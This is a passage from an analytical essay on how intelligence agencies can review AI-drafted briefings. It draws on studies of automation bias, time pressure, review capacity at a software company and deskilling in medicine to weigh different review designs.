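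A trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, provides better evidence. Fifty physicians worked on complex written cases. Those with access to the language model GPT-4 scored a median of 76 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impressions, or may have asked the model poor questions. The trial tested neither explanation. The veterinary radiologists who judged first were similarly reluctant to change their minds, although the AI was more accurate than they were.

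People may also mark a text down because they think a machine wrote it. Hazra and colleagues cite an experiment with academic theses in which Fiedler and Döpke showed evaluators identical texts with different labels. The evaluators favoured the texts labelled human-written, even when the label was false. Evaluators who didn't know the source struggled to tell AI-written academic text from human writing and often rated the two similar in quality.

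This kind of prejudice could make an intelligence agency's products worse. Suppose 5 per cent of AI drafts and 10 per cent of analysts' own first drafts are flawed. An editor who dislikes the model's style sends back 40 of every 100 AI drafts for an analyst to rewrite from scratch. On average, 2 of the 40 rejected drafts will be flawed, compared with 4 of their replacements. The editor will probably feel that he has been strict with the machine, but if he objected only to the prose, his rejections are no better evidence that he checked the content than a large number of edits would be.

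Labelling a draft as AI-written may not make people edit it more. In the study by Hazra and colleagues, people who weren't told the source of the abstracts edited the AI versions much less than the human ones. Disclosing the source narrowed this gap, mainly because people edited the human versions less, and it changed how much they edited the AI versions only slightly. If reviewers behaved the same way, the main effect of labelling AI drafts would be less scrutiny of analysts' own drafts.

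### Do experience, accountability and warnings help?

Experienced reviewers seem to be less swayed by wrong suggestions, though not in every study. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms, which are dangerous bulges in blood vessels. When the AI reported false findings, inexperienced readers rated 23 per cent of scans as unremarkable, down from 63 per cent without AI. Very experienced readers rated 63 per cent as unremarkable in both cases. Each group made only 30 such readings with AI and 30 without, so the lack of any effect among the very experienced readers could partly be luck.

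Parasuraman and Manzey found both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners, and research has found that experienced pilots can be more likely to miss events that the automation fails to report. The type of experience also matters. The radiologists were experienced in reading images, while Horowitz and Kahn measured experience with AI. A veteran analyst who has just started to use a language model may know the country she covers extremely well but have little idea where the model usually goes wrong.

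Dratsch suggested in *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, a news article from the Radiological Society of North America, that people rely less on AI when they feel accountable for their own decisions. Evidence from aviation only partly supports this. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had professional pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Those pilots may simply have been more conscientious, in which case requiring a signature on every AI draft would do little to make other reviewers check more carefully.

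The pilots also tended to remember seeing expected cues that had not been there. An agency that later asks a reviewer whether she checked the cable behind a claim may therefore get a sincere but wrong answer. A record of which cables she opened would be more reliable, although it could not show how carefully she read them.

General warnings have a mixed record. The students in Skitka's experiment knew their aid could be wrong but still followed most of its wrong instructions. In another experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick taught people specifically about automation bias and the errors it causes. The training led them to follow fewer wrong instructions, but they missed as many unannounced events as before. Working in pairs did not help with either problem.

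If the same is true of intelligence reviewers, a course on automation bias might lead the analyst to open the embassy cable and correct the sentence about exports. It would be much less likely to make her search the uncited reports, where she might find the union leader's call.

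## What happens to review when the briefing deadline is close?

The President's Daily Brief has to go out on schedule, whether or not its editors have finished checking it. An editor who runs out of time can release an item as it stands, cut the sentence he doubts, or hold the whole item for another day. Holding it is safest for accuracy, but the item may then reach the White House too late to be of much use, as when an estimate of how long a strike will last arrives after the union has settled.

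Suppose the draft of the invented strike item is due at 6 p.m., editing closes at midnight, and the briefer leaves with the finished product at 6 a.m. Until midnight, the editors can open reports, phone the analyst and ask the energy economists about a sentence. After that, a small overnight staff can read new reporting and correct a fact, but the NSA colleague who handled the intercept of the union leader's call has gone home. The overnight staff could find the intercept themselves, but only if they had a reason to look for it.

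AI could ease this problem by producing the draft at noon instead of six, but people who want faster intelligence tend to see the saved time as a reason to publish sooner. The Cipher Brief argues that policymakers often make decisions faster than a daily briefing cycle allows. It describes a hypothetical ambassador who questions an AI system and receives a validated assessment in the 30 minutes before a meeting. At three minutes per report, a person could open at most ten reports in that time.

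SCSP, which held workshops with intelligence practitioners and technologists in Washington and Canberra, reports that participants found editing and review inefficient and time-consuming, though they also called it a core function. It urges managers to deliver insight faster while keeping strict standards. SCSP is arguing for speed here, and it doesn't report how often editors have had to release work before they finished checking it.

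### What can an editor check in 40 minutes?

Six editors who each work eight hours have 48 hours in total, or two hours for each of 24 drafts. If AI raises the number of drafts to 72 and nobody hires more editors, each draft gets 40 minutes.

The strike item has a source file of forty reports. If the draft cites 15 of them and each report takes three minutes to read, an editor might divide the time like this:

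| Task | With two hours | With 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Read and edit the draft | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Check the wording against the standards | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Open the cited reports | 45 minutes, all 15 | 15 minutes, 5 of 15 |
| Open the uncited reports | 50 minutes, 16 of 25 | None |

With two hours, the editor is certain to open the embassy cable that contradicts the sentence about exports. If he picks uncited reports at random, he also has a 64 per cent chance of opening the intercept. With 40 minutes, he has no chance of opening the intercept, and his chance of opening the cable falls to one in three unless the sentence makes him suspicious.

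He could skip the style checks and spend that time on uncited reports, but he probably won't. He can't release an item he hasn't read, and the president may notice a muddled sentence, while nobody will notice an unopened report. Even two hours isn't much for a large source file. In the earlier example with 200 reports, 50 minutes would cover only a tenth of the uncited ones.

The 40-minute average also holds only if drafts arrive steadily through the day. If half of the 72 drafts come in during the last two hours, the editors have 12 working hours between them for 36 drafts, or 20 minutes per draft. That isn't enough for even the first two tasks in the table.

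### Do people rely more on a machine when they are short of time?

Reviewers often rely more on AI when time is short, though the effect in experiments is modest and doesn't always appear. The 28 pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* moved 48 per cent of the way towards the AI's estimate without time pressure and 54 per cent with it. More experienced participants relied on the AI less. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports almost the same averages, 49 and 55 per cent, but it appears to describe the same experiment, so it isn't independent confirmation.

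The difference is small in practice. If a manager expects the strike to last one more week and the draft's forecast is two, the extra six percentage points would move his estimate by about ten hours.

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, measured over-reliance on AI, which is closer to a failure of review. Participants prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by following a set of rules. An AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, a second-best one 20 per cent and a wrong one 20 per cent. The researchers counted it as over-reliance when a participant gave the same wrong or second-best answer as the AI.

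In the first experiment, 159 people worked through four five-minute blocks, two of which had timers on the screen. Among those who saw the AI's advice before answering, over-reliance was 51 per cent without timers and 56 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be chance. One reason the difference was small may be that people who had worked with timers kept working fast after the timers disappeared. Editors who get used to spending 40 minutes on each draft may likewise not slow down on a quiet day.

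The second experiment avoided this problem by giving each of 316 people either timers throughout or none. This time, over-reliance rose significantly under time pressure for people who saw the advice first. But they were faster than people who had to answer before seeing the advice, and about as accurate.

Swaroop and colleagues also cite work by Cao and colleagues in which time pressure sometimes increased reliance on AI and sometimes reduced it, depending on the task and on when the pressure began. A hurried analyst might ignore the draft and keep her own first guess, because considering the draft's argument takes time.

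High stakes can put pressure on people without shortening their time. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), people who stood to lose money spent 40 per cent longer on their first decision and 10 per cent longer considering the AI's advice, but they didn't use the advice better and their accuracy fell somewhat. People under time pressure relied on the advice more and were also less accurate. The officials who re-examined the report on the Chinese ship just before the boarding did find the error. High stakes can therefore prompt a useful check, but the experiment is a reason not to rely on them for one.

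### Can an early AI draft improve rushed work?

*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) reports the experiment most like an analyst's job. The 393 participants received documents that differed in relevance, trustworthiness and point of view, and had to reach a decision on a civic question and defend it in an essay. They had either 10 or 30 minutes, and could use a language model throughout, only in the first third of the time, only in the last third, or not at all.

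People who had the model from the start wrote better essays than those who began alone when the time limit was 10 minutes, but worse ones when it was 30. With 30 minutes, the people who started with the model also remembered less of the documents. The extra time substantially improved the work of people who began alone but did little for those who began with the model.

Although the participants were writing rather than reviewing, and the model didn't give them a finished draft, the results suggest that an AI draft is most useful when an analyst would otherwise have to write in a rush. They also cast doubt on whether more time alone would fix review, because a reviewer who starts from the draft may spend the extra hour polishing it. An agency can't rely on her to notice this problem, since the participants' ratings of their own thinking hardly varied between the groups.

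### What happened to review at a company that doubled its output?

There seem to be no published figures on how intelligence reviewers have coped with more drafts, but software companies keep detailed records of a similar process. A programmer who wants to change a shared program submits a "pull request". A colleague normally reviews it, and if it passes, someone merges the change into the program.

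*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, monthly pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

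The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The share that AI reviewed automatically rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

Applying those shares to the growth in volume gives a rough picture of where the extra work went.

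| Human review | Out of 100 pull requests before | Out of 310 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Approved or discussed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |

Reviewers as a group commented on more pull requests than before, but for each additional one they commented on, more than three were approved without comment or went through with no human review. A reviewer may read carefully and approve without comment, just as an analyst may read an intelligence draft carefully and leave it unchanged, but reviewers seem unlikely to have read twice as much with the same care.

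Reviewers don't seem to have been laxer with AI work. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were just as likely to get a human review. They also received about 9 per cent more comments and took about 20 per cent longer from first human review to completion. This suggests the problem was volume. An agency whose reviewers are properly sceptical of AI drafts could still lose much of its checking.

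The waiting times also support this. He and colleagues found that, before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests that received a human comment took at least about 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Overall waiting times recovered because more of the work bypassed this kind of review, not because reviewers got through it faster.

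Results from open-source projects, where the code is public and often anyone can contribute, are less consistent. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human review was typically about 8 percentage points less common for AI pull requests than for others. The gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific users may account for most of it. For contributors classed as "fleet operators", apparently people who run many AI agents, the review rate fell from about 50 per cent to below 30. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI closed without any explicit review, and that those from people with no formal responsibility for the code passed fastest.

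### What does a flat revert rate show?

The share of pull requests (proposed code changes) that the company's programmers later undid, or "reverted", declined slightly, which suggests that reviewers were not letting through much more bad code. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The share of pull requests that people merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat.

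The stable revert rate is good evidence that quality did not suddenly drop. It may also mean that much of the earlier human review added little, at least for routine changes. But the number of failures can grow even when the rate is stable. A company that merges three times as many changes and reverts the same share of them has three times as many to undo. Programmers also revert a change only after someone notices a problem. He and colleagues warn that the measure misses undetected defects and code that will be hard to maintain.

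The nearest equivalent in intelligence is the share of products that an agency withdraws or corrects. If that share stayed flat while output tripled, officials could reasonably conclude that AI drafting had caused no obvious disaster, but not that reviewers were finding what the drafts left out. An agency doesn't withdraw a report for omitting an intercept that no reader knows about.

### Does checking a draft take longer than writing one?

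If editing an AI draft takes longer than writing from scratch, AI drafting adds to the deadline problem. *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, a 2026 Dartmouth news release, says that physicians may spend more time editing AI replies to patients than they would need to write their own. It describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations, which appears to be a very large test of that claim.

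*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) compared AI drafts with replies that clinicians had written, and estimated how much a clinician would have to add and delete to turn the draft into the reply. The researchers did not time anyone. They trained models on about 144,000 conversations and drew their test sets, of 100 to 300 messages each, from another 2,000.

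The best models would have reduced this editing by 25 to 26 per cent. In one of the best cases, the draft contained 43 per cent of what the clinician wanted to say, but only 20 per cent of the draft matched the clinician's reply, so most of the editing would have been deletion. A long intelligence draft could create the same burden, since an editor has to read and judge a paragraph before cutting it.

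A colleague's reply wouldn't have been a better starting point. When Seegmiller and colleagues treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another, the estimated editing fell by only 24 per cent. Much of that editing therefore reflects differences between experts rather than mistakes by the AI. In practice, clinicians may not make all those changes. In the Dutch hospital trial, those who kept a substantial part of an AI draft usually kept most of its words, though many would presumably have written something different if they had started from a blank page.

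Tim Burdick, a physician on the Dartmouth team, says colleagues report saving about a quarter of their time on short messages. He guesses that a draft helps substantially only if the physician has to change less than 30 per cent of it, and that changing 75 per cent may take longer than starting again. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a measured saving of about 20 seconds per message, though the mental effort of reviewing drafts may offset it. Seegmiller and colleagues cite several other studies that found minimal savings.

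The evidence therefore supports a small time saving on short, routine text but is inconclusive for longer text. A clinician can also finish sooner by checking less, so a measured saving isn't necessarily good news. An agency that times its analysts should also measure the share of errors they catch.

### Should agencies cut layers of review or spend the saved time on checking?

SCSP, whose report grew out of a joint project with the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, leans towards cutting layers of management review. It reasons that authors will need fewer of them if they can use AI to check their own sourcing and analysis. Participants from private firms said that stages with a lot of human redundancy could become shorter or disappear. One warned that agencies would eventually have to rethink the jobs of first- and second-line supervisors, since reviewing is a core part of those jobs.

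An editor with 40 minutes won't open the uncited reports, and a second editor with the same 40 minutes probably won't either. Software could go through all forty reports before the first editor has finished reading the draft. If it reliably flagged the intercept, the agency could replace a layer of hurried reading with software and have a better check than before. But if the software only confirmed that each sentence had a citation, the agency would lose people who might have asked an awkward question and be no better at catching omissions.

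Some practitioners at the same workshops, mindful of past intelligence failures, defended review as a series of checks. SCSP also notes that managers use review to develop their staff, and that a professional editor may be the first reader without deep knowledge of the subject. Agencies that cut a layer of review would lose these benefits even if the software caught every factual error.

He and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from the software company. They say planning for review capacity matters as much as planning for output. They advise organisations to set targets for how much work people review and how thoroughly, and to decide in advance what can go out without human review. An agency that followed this advice might give routine summaries a light check and reserve full checks for items that someone could act on. Without such a plan, the items that arrive closest to the deadline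 get the least attention.

An agency can protect review without giving up all the extra output. Suppose analysts used to spend six hours on each of the 24 products, or 144 hours in total, and AI reduces this to two hours. If they spend all 144 hours drafting, they can produce 72 drafts, but the editors' 48 hours then allow only 40 minutes per draft. If the agency instead moved some analysts to review, it could divide the combined 192 hours equally between drafting and checking. It would then publish 48 products, twice as many as before, with two hours of review for each. The experiment by Zhi and colleagues suggests that reviewers would get more out of those two hours if they read the reports before the draft.

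## Do analysts lose the ability to sort raw reporting themselves?

Reading the raw reports before the draft helps only if the reviewer can tell which reports matter. Analysts have traditionally learned this through triage, the daily work of sorting incoming reporting. If a model takes over the sorting, experienced analysts may get worse at it and new ones may never learn it.

### What does an analyst learn by sorting?

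Part of triage is knowing a source's record in more detail than a single reliability rating can show. Suppose a shipping agent tells the embassy that the dockers' strike is about to collapse. An analyst who has spent two years reading his reports and later seeing what happened remembers that he twice predicted the end of a strike far too early, but is nearly always right about which tankers are due.

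She also has to notice what is new. A newcomer may think a cable about a meeting between the union leader and the labour minister is important if he doesn't know that the two have met every month for years. The phrase "the other matter" in an intercepted call looks trivial unless the reader knows that the speakers have never used it before. The analyst learns what an ordinary week looks like by reading repetitive reports, even if she cites none of them.

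Noticing that expected reporting has stopped is harder, because no single report shows it. Suppose the union's treasurer normally appears in intercepts on four days out of five, and then three days pass without him. If the days are independent, the chance of this is 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent. He may have gone away to sign an agreement, or the NSA may have lost access to his phone. If he normally appears on only one day in five, the chance is 0.8³, or 51 per cent, and the silence means very little. A reviewer who doesn't know his usual pattern can't tell whether his absence is unusual.

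An analyst also remembers old reports that become important when a new one arrives. In March she may have set aside a report that the union could afford six weeks of strike pay, because there was no strike. In the fifth week of a strike, that report matters a great deal. A model that receives only the forty current reports won't have it, and one that can search the archive won't find it unless something prompts a search.

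These skills help a reviewer know what to ask about a draft that reads well. Any expert on strikes might ask whether the army could load the tankers, but only someone who has followed this union's communications would ask what happened to the treasurer.

### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument about automation and skill in her 1983 article *Ironies of Automation*, which dealt mainly with industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave a person to monitor the machine and take over if it fails. But people keep a skill by using it, so an operator who only monitors will gradually get worse at running the plant by hand. When he has to take over, something unusual has probably happened, so he needs more skill than normal.

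Operators also need to know the current state of the plant. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled a process manually might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator who steps in only when an alarm sounds doesn't have that knowledge.

She also pointed out that the first people to monitor automated plants had run them by hand, and that later generations would not have this experience. The most reliable systems might need the most investment in training, because their operators would hardly ever get to practise.

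The argument applies to triage, but with the important difference that no alarm sounds when a model leaves out the union leader's call, so the analyst doesn't know to take over. However, she usually has hours to act rather than seconds, and she can phone a colleague who still reads the raw reporting.

Bainbridge's article makes an argument but reports no measurements, and it leaves open what goes wrong. Trained analysts could lose the skill of sorting, or newcomers could fail to acquire it. Both groups could also keep their skill but make less effort while the tool is on. A manager might solve a lack of effort by changing the workflow, but people who never learned to sort would need training.

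### Do trained people lose a skill?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The standard measure of how well doctors find growths is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous.

Sánchez describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced AI with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found an adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after, or six fewer patients per 100 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

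The researchers didn't assign examinations at random, so something other than AI may have caused the decline. If doctors tended to use the software for patients who seemed likely to have growths, for example, the remaining patients would have had fewer to find. Sánchez treats the result as an early signal and says it doesn't show that any loss of skill is lasting or occurs in other specialties.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no such loss. In their trial, 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics carried out 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) of 5 millimetres or more. The six experienced doctors did so in 28.3 per cent of examinations before they used the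 software and 27.2 per cent afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once people stop using the software. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

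The Norwegian trial was also too small to rule out a moderate loss. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes an odds ratio of 0.76, which would mean a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the decline in Poland. A study by Okumura and colleagues found no decline in unaided detection either, but doctors may have improved enough with experience over its three years to hide a loss.

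The Polish arrangement is closer to what analysts will face. An agency that introduces AI triage is unlikely to remove it, so reviewers will use the model for most of their work but occasionally have to search a file themselves. If people do worse under those conditions, knowing that they might recover after giving up the model is little reassurance.

### Do newcomers ever gain it?

The Norwegian trial also included seven less experienced doctors. They found a polyp in 31.9 per cent of examinations before they had the software, 39.5 per cent while they used it and 36.3 per cent afterwards. The final rate was higher than the first mostly because the three doctors with the lowest rates at the start did only 56 examinations between them in the last phase. The other four went from 37.5 to 38.8 per cent. After adjusting for differences between doctors and patients, Pedersen and colleagues found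 no significant lasting effect, good or bad.

Training with AI might even help people work without it. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared three doctors who had trained with detection software and three who had trained without it, using the first 1,000 examinations that each did without AI after training. The AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5 per cent of examinations, compared with 30.3 per cent for the others. They also seem to have spent about a minute longer looking, perhaps because they had learned from frequent alerts to inspect the bowel carefully, but the timing data were missing for 38 per cent of examinations.

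Although the study included 6,000 patients, it compared only three people with three others, so this result is less firm than it looks. Orzeszko and colleagues cite earlier research in which trainees' detection rates ranged from 14 to 36 per cent, so one unusually good trainee could account for much of the gap.

The software also works differently from AI triage. It marks a spot on a screen that the trainee is already watching, so she sees both what it flags and what it doesn't. When a model selects 15 reports out of 40, the analyst doesn't see the other 25 unless she looks for them. An equivalent program for an analyst would highlight important reports in a queue she still reads in full, and that might well teach her something.

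Experiments in which AI supplies the answers are less encouraging. In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues reported on nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey who practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better during practice than those without one, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam taken without AI. A version designed to give hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

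In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found a similar pattern among adults. They asked 52 mostly junior programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those without one. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the part of the test most like review.

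How people use AI help seems to matter more than how often they use it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI help available on request, then alone again. People who asked for help did worse once it was gone. But after accounting for initial ability and independent effort, the number of requests made no difference to how much people improved. Those who tried harder to solve puzzles themselves improved more. They chose how hard to try, so their effort may partly reflect motivation.

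A new analyst gets much more practice and feedback by sorting the forty reports herself and then comparing her selection with the model's than by starting from the model's fifteen. It is uncertain how much this would matter after several years on the job, because these experiments were short and tested material with clear right answers. An analyst, by contrast, may not find out for months, or ever, whether she was right to set a report aside.

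Losing the work that trains new analysts could harm agencies even if veterans keep their skills. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the most experienced radiologists were the hardest to mislead. Agencies that rely on similar resistance from their analysts would be depending on experience that later staff won't have, as Bainbridge warned.

### Do people make less effort while the tool is on?

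Analysts probably do lose this ability, at least on some tasks. For the 2025 paper *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Hao-Ping Lee, Advait Sarkar and colleagues surveyed 319 people who use generative AI at work and collected 936 examples of tasks. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those more confident in themselves reported more. The survey relied on self-reports and can't show what caused this pattern. People may trust AI most on easy tasks, which need less thought anyway.

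Eye movements are a more direct measure. Pedersen and colleagues cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when they used polyp-detection software. They suggest this could explain the Polish decline, if doctors who got used to searching less with AI also searched less without it. That would be a change of habit, and the doctors might still recognise an adenoma as well as before when they looked at one.

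Reduced effort could do more lasting damage in intelligence than in colonoscopy, because an analyst has to remember last month's reporting to notice that the treasurer has gone silent or that strike pay is about to run out. A doctor can examine today's patients without remembering last month's. In the experiment by Zhi and colleagues, people who had 30 minutes and started with a language model remembered less of the documents. After a month of reading only what the model selects, an analyst might judge a source as well as before but no longer know what reporting to expect.

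She may not realise this, because she will have read a lot of fluent text about the country. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, warns that analysts may give AI assessments too much weight because the assessments sound authoritative.

### Would the loss matter?

Delegation isn't bad in itself. Martin describes intelligence work as delegated sense-making, meant to reduce uncertainty and give decision-makers a competitive advantage. On this account, a president doesn't need to be able to interpret an intercept himself.

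Others rely on an analyst to make sense of raw reporting, and when she hands triage to a model, she delegates part of that work. Nobody expects the president to find an intercept that a briefing item left out, but if the agency still expects the analyst to find it, she needs some skill at triage or another way to check the model's work.

Agencies have accepted similar losses of skill before. The Aspen Institute (2024) reports that the CIA was already using AI for triage, translation and transcription. Few people would want analysts to give up keyword search to keep up their skill at searching paper files. Analysts could also never read everything that an agency like the NSA intercepts.

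An analyst who searches for "pay offer" has already decided that the pay offer matters. With AI triage, the model selects what matters, and she may never think to ask about the offer. Translation is closer to AI triage than keyword search is, since an analyst who reads a translated call without knowing the language can't see what the translator missed. But she can still ask a linguist to listen to the call again because she knows it took place, whereas she may never learn of a call that AI triage leaves out.

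Another reply is that analysts could use the time they save to deepen their expertise. *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also in the CIA's journal, cites Alice Borene's argument that routine updates and summaries of fragmented reporting take up much of an analyst's time. She argues that AI might be able to do this work under human supervision. An analyst with an extra hour a day could learn the local language or talk to people who have worked in the port.

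That would make her better at noticing when a draft ignores the army or misunderstands the union. It would help less with the missing treasurer, because she still would not have read the traffic. Managers may also use the hour for something else, as the software company did when it told its staff to double their output.

Analysts may also no longer need some of these skills. A database can store every forecast a source has made and whether it came true, probably more reliably than anyone's memory. A simple program could count the treasurer's appearances and flag a three-day silence. An archive search could find the report on strike pay. If these tools work, a reviewer may only need to know what to check with them.

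This is a good argument for building the tools, but they protect against the drafting model's mistakes only if they work independently of it. If one system chooses the reports, writes the draft and decides whether a silence is worth mentioning, the same error could affect all three steps. Someone also has to check the tools, which is difficult in an office where nobody has sorted the traffic by hand.

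### What data would decide it?

To measure triage skill directly, an agency could take a source file from an old case, have experts who know the outcome agree on the 20 reports that mattered, and ask analysts unfamiliar with the case to find them without AI. Testing veterans at three points, with a different file each time, would help separate the possible effects. The scores below are invented.

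| If AI triage causes | Before AI | On an AI-free day during routine use | After a month without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 14 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| A temporary decline | 14 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| A longer-lasting loss | 14 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 11 of 20 |

The Polish study compared the first two columns and the Norwegian trial compared the first and the last. An agency would need all three columns and a group that kept sorting by hand to tell the effect of AI from the effect of a harder file.

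The test wouldn't need to be very large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 70 to 60 per cent of important reports found, each condition would need about

7.85 × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 353

judgements on important reports, where 7.85 comes from the usual 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power. With 20 important reports per file, that is 18 analysts per condition. The real number would be higher, because one analyst's 20 answers are not independent, but a large agency could probably manage it.

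An old file tests whether analysts can recognise what matters, but not whether they know the current reporting on the country they cover. To test that, the agency could ask an analyst which regular sources have stopped reporting in the past fortnight and compare her answer with the records.

The agency could randomly assign some recruits to sort raw reports by hand for their first year and others to start with the model, then give both groups the same sorting test. If those who started with the model did as well, the worry about lost training would look much weaker. If they did worse, the agency would still need to find out whether this affects review, which it could do by giving both groups drafts that omit important reports and comparing how many omissions they catch. If the recruits who started with the model caught just as many, perhaps with the help of better search tools, that would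 support the view that analysts no longer need to be good at sorting by hand.

Records of everyday AI use alone are unlikely to answer these questions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that data sets from deployed AI systems can contain millions of observations but no measure of learning, while experiments that measure learning have at most about a thousand participants. It adds that tutoring platforms routinely measure learning from logs because their designers built them to. An agency could likewise record which reports an analyst opens before she sees the model's selection, and link those records to her test results.

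There may be little time left to measure veteran analysts' skills before they depend on AI. According to Semafor, the CIA's deputy director said in April 2026 that the agency would have AI co-workers in all its analytic platforms within two years.

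## Which ways of organising the review catch more?

The analyst can miss the union leader's call because she never opened it, or because the draft had already persuaded her by the time she opened it. These failures need different remedies. No one seems to have published a test of any review design on AI-drafted intelligence, so the evidence comes mostly from medicine, airport security and laboratory search tasks.

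### A judgement before the draft

To reduce anchoring, an agency could ask the reviewer to spend ten minutes writing down her own estimate before opening the draft. In experiments where people judged first, they followed the machine somewhat less but did not become noticeably more accurate, so a number may not be the most useful thing for her to write.

A short list of questions to answer from the source file would probably help reviewers catch more, but the list is limited by what its writer thinks to ask. For example, if she thinks a strike is only about pay, all her questions will be about pay. No one seems to have tested such lists on human reviewers.

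### A list of the uncited reports

To help reviewers catch omissions, software could list the reports in the source file that the draft doesn't cite, showing the title, date, origin and opening sentence of each. The list for the strike item would have 25 lines, which the reviewer could read in about four minutes at ten seconds a line, but a list of 160 lines would take her about 27 minutes.

The opening sentence should be copied directly from the report. If the drafting model writes a summary instead, its summary of the intercept may repeat the mistake that led it to set the intercept aside. The list also can't include a report that never reached the source file.

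*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which an eye tracker showed people which parts of an image they had not yet looked at. These people didn't search more thoroughly and were just as likely to miss rare targets. Similarly, a reviewer might not open a report just because software shows that she hasn't, although a line about an intercept tells her more than an unexamined patch of an image does.

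### Links and highlights

Linking each sentence to its source makes false statements quicker to find. If links cut the time needed to check each cited report from three minutes to two, an editor with 15 minutes could check seven reports instead of five.

*After the Intelligence Cycle*, written by practitioners for The Cipher Brief, proposes recording each piece of information with its source, the system action that brought it up and the decisions analysts made about it. A reviewer could then see whether a person or a model chose a report. The practitioners want these records to come from human analysts, because a model's account of its reasoning may not be the real reason for its conclusion. They are describing their own system and acknowledge that they have yet to prove it over a long period.

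Links do little to help reviewers find omissions, because every link starts from a sentence in the draft. A log of what the system did could help if it also recorded the reports that the model left out.

Software can also highlight doubtful words, but whether this helps depends on how it selects them. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, gave 30 programmers code that an early AI model had written. Highlighting the words the model had rated least probable was no better than highlighting nothing. A model may give a word a low probability simply because several would do, as with "halted" and "stopped". Programmers worked faster and made more targeted changes when the highlights marked places they were likely to edit. But the researchers had found those places by watching nine other programmers correct the same code, and an agency would have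 no such record of corrections for a new draft.

### One reviewer for the text and another for the file

Adding a second reader is a common remedy, with mixed results. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes the practice in the Australian state of Victoria, where two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles disagreements. It also cites research in which two searchers tended to miss the same targets. Becker and colleagues cite that research too, along with a study in which a second reader did help with rare targets.

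Two reviewers who each catch 30 per cent of omissions together catch 51 per cent if their misses are independent, but only 30 per cent if they miss the same ones.

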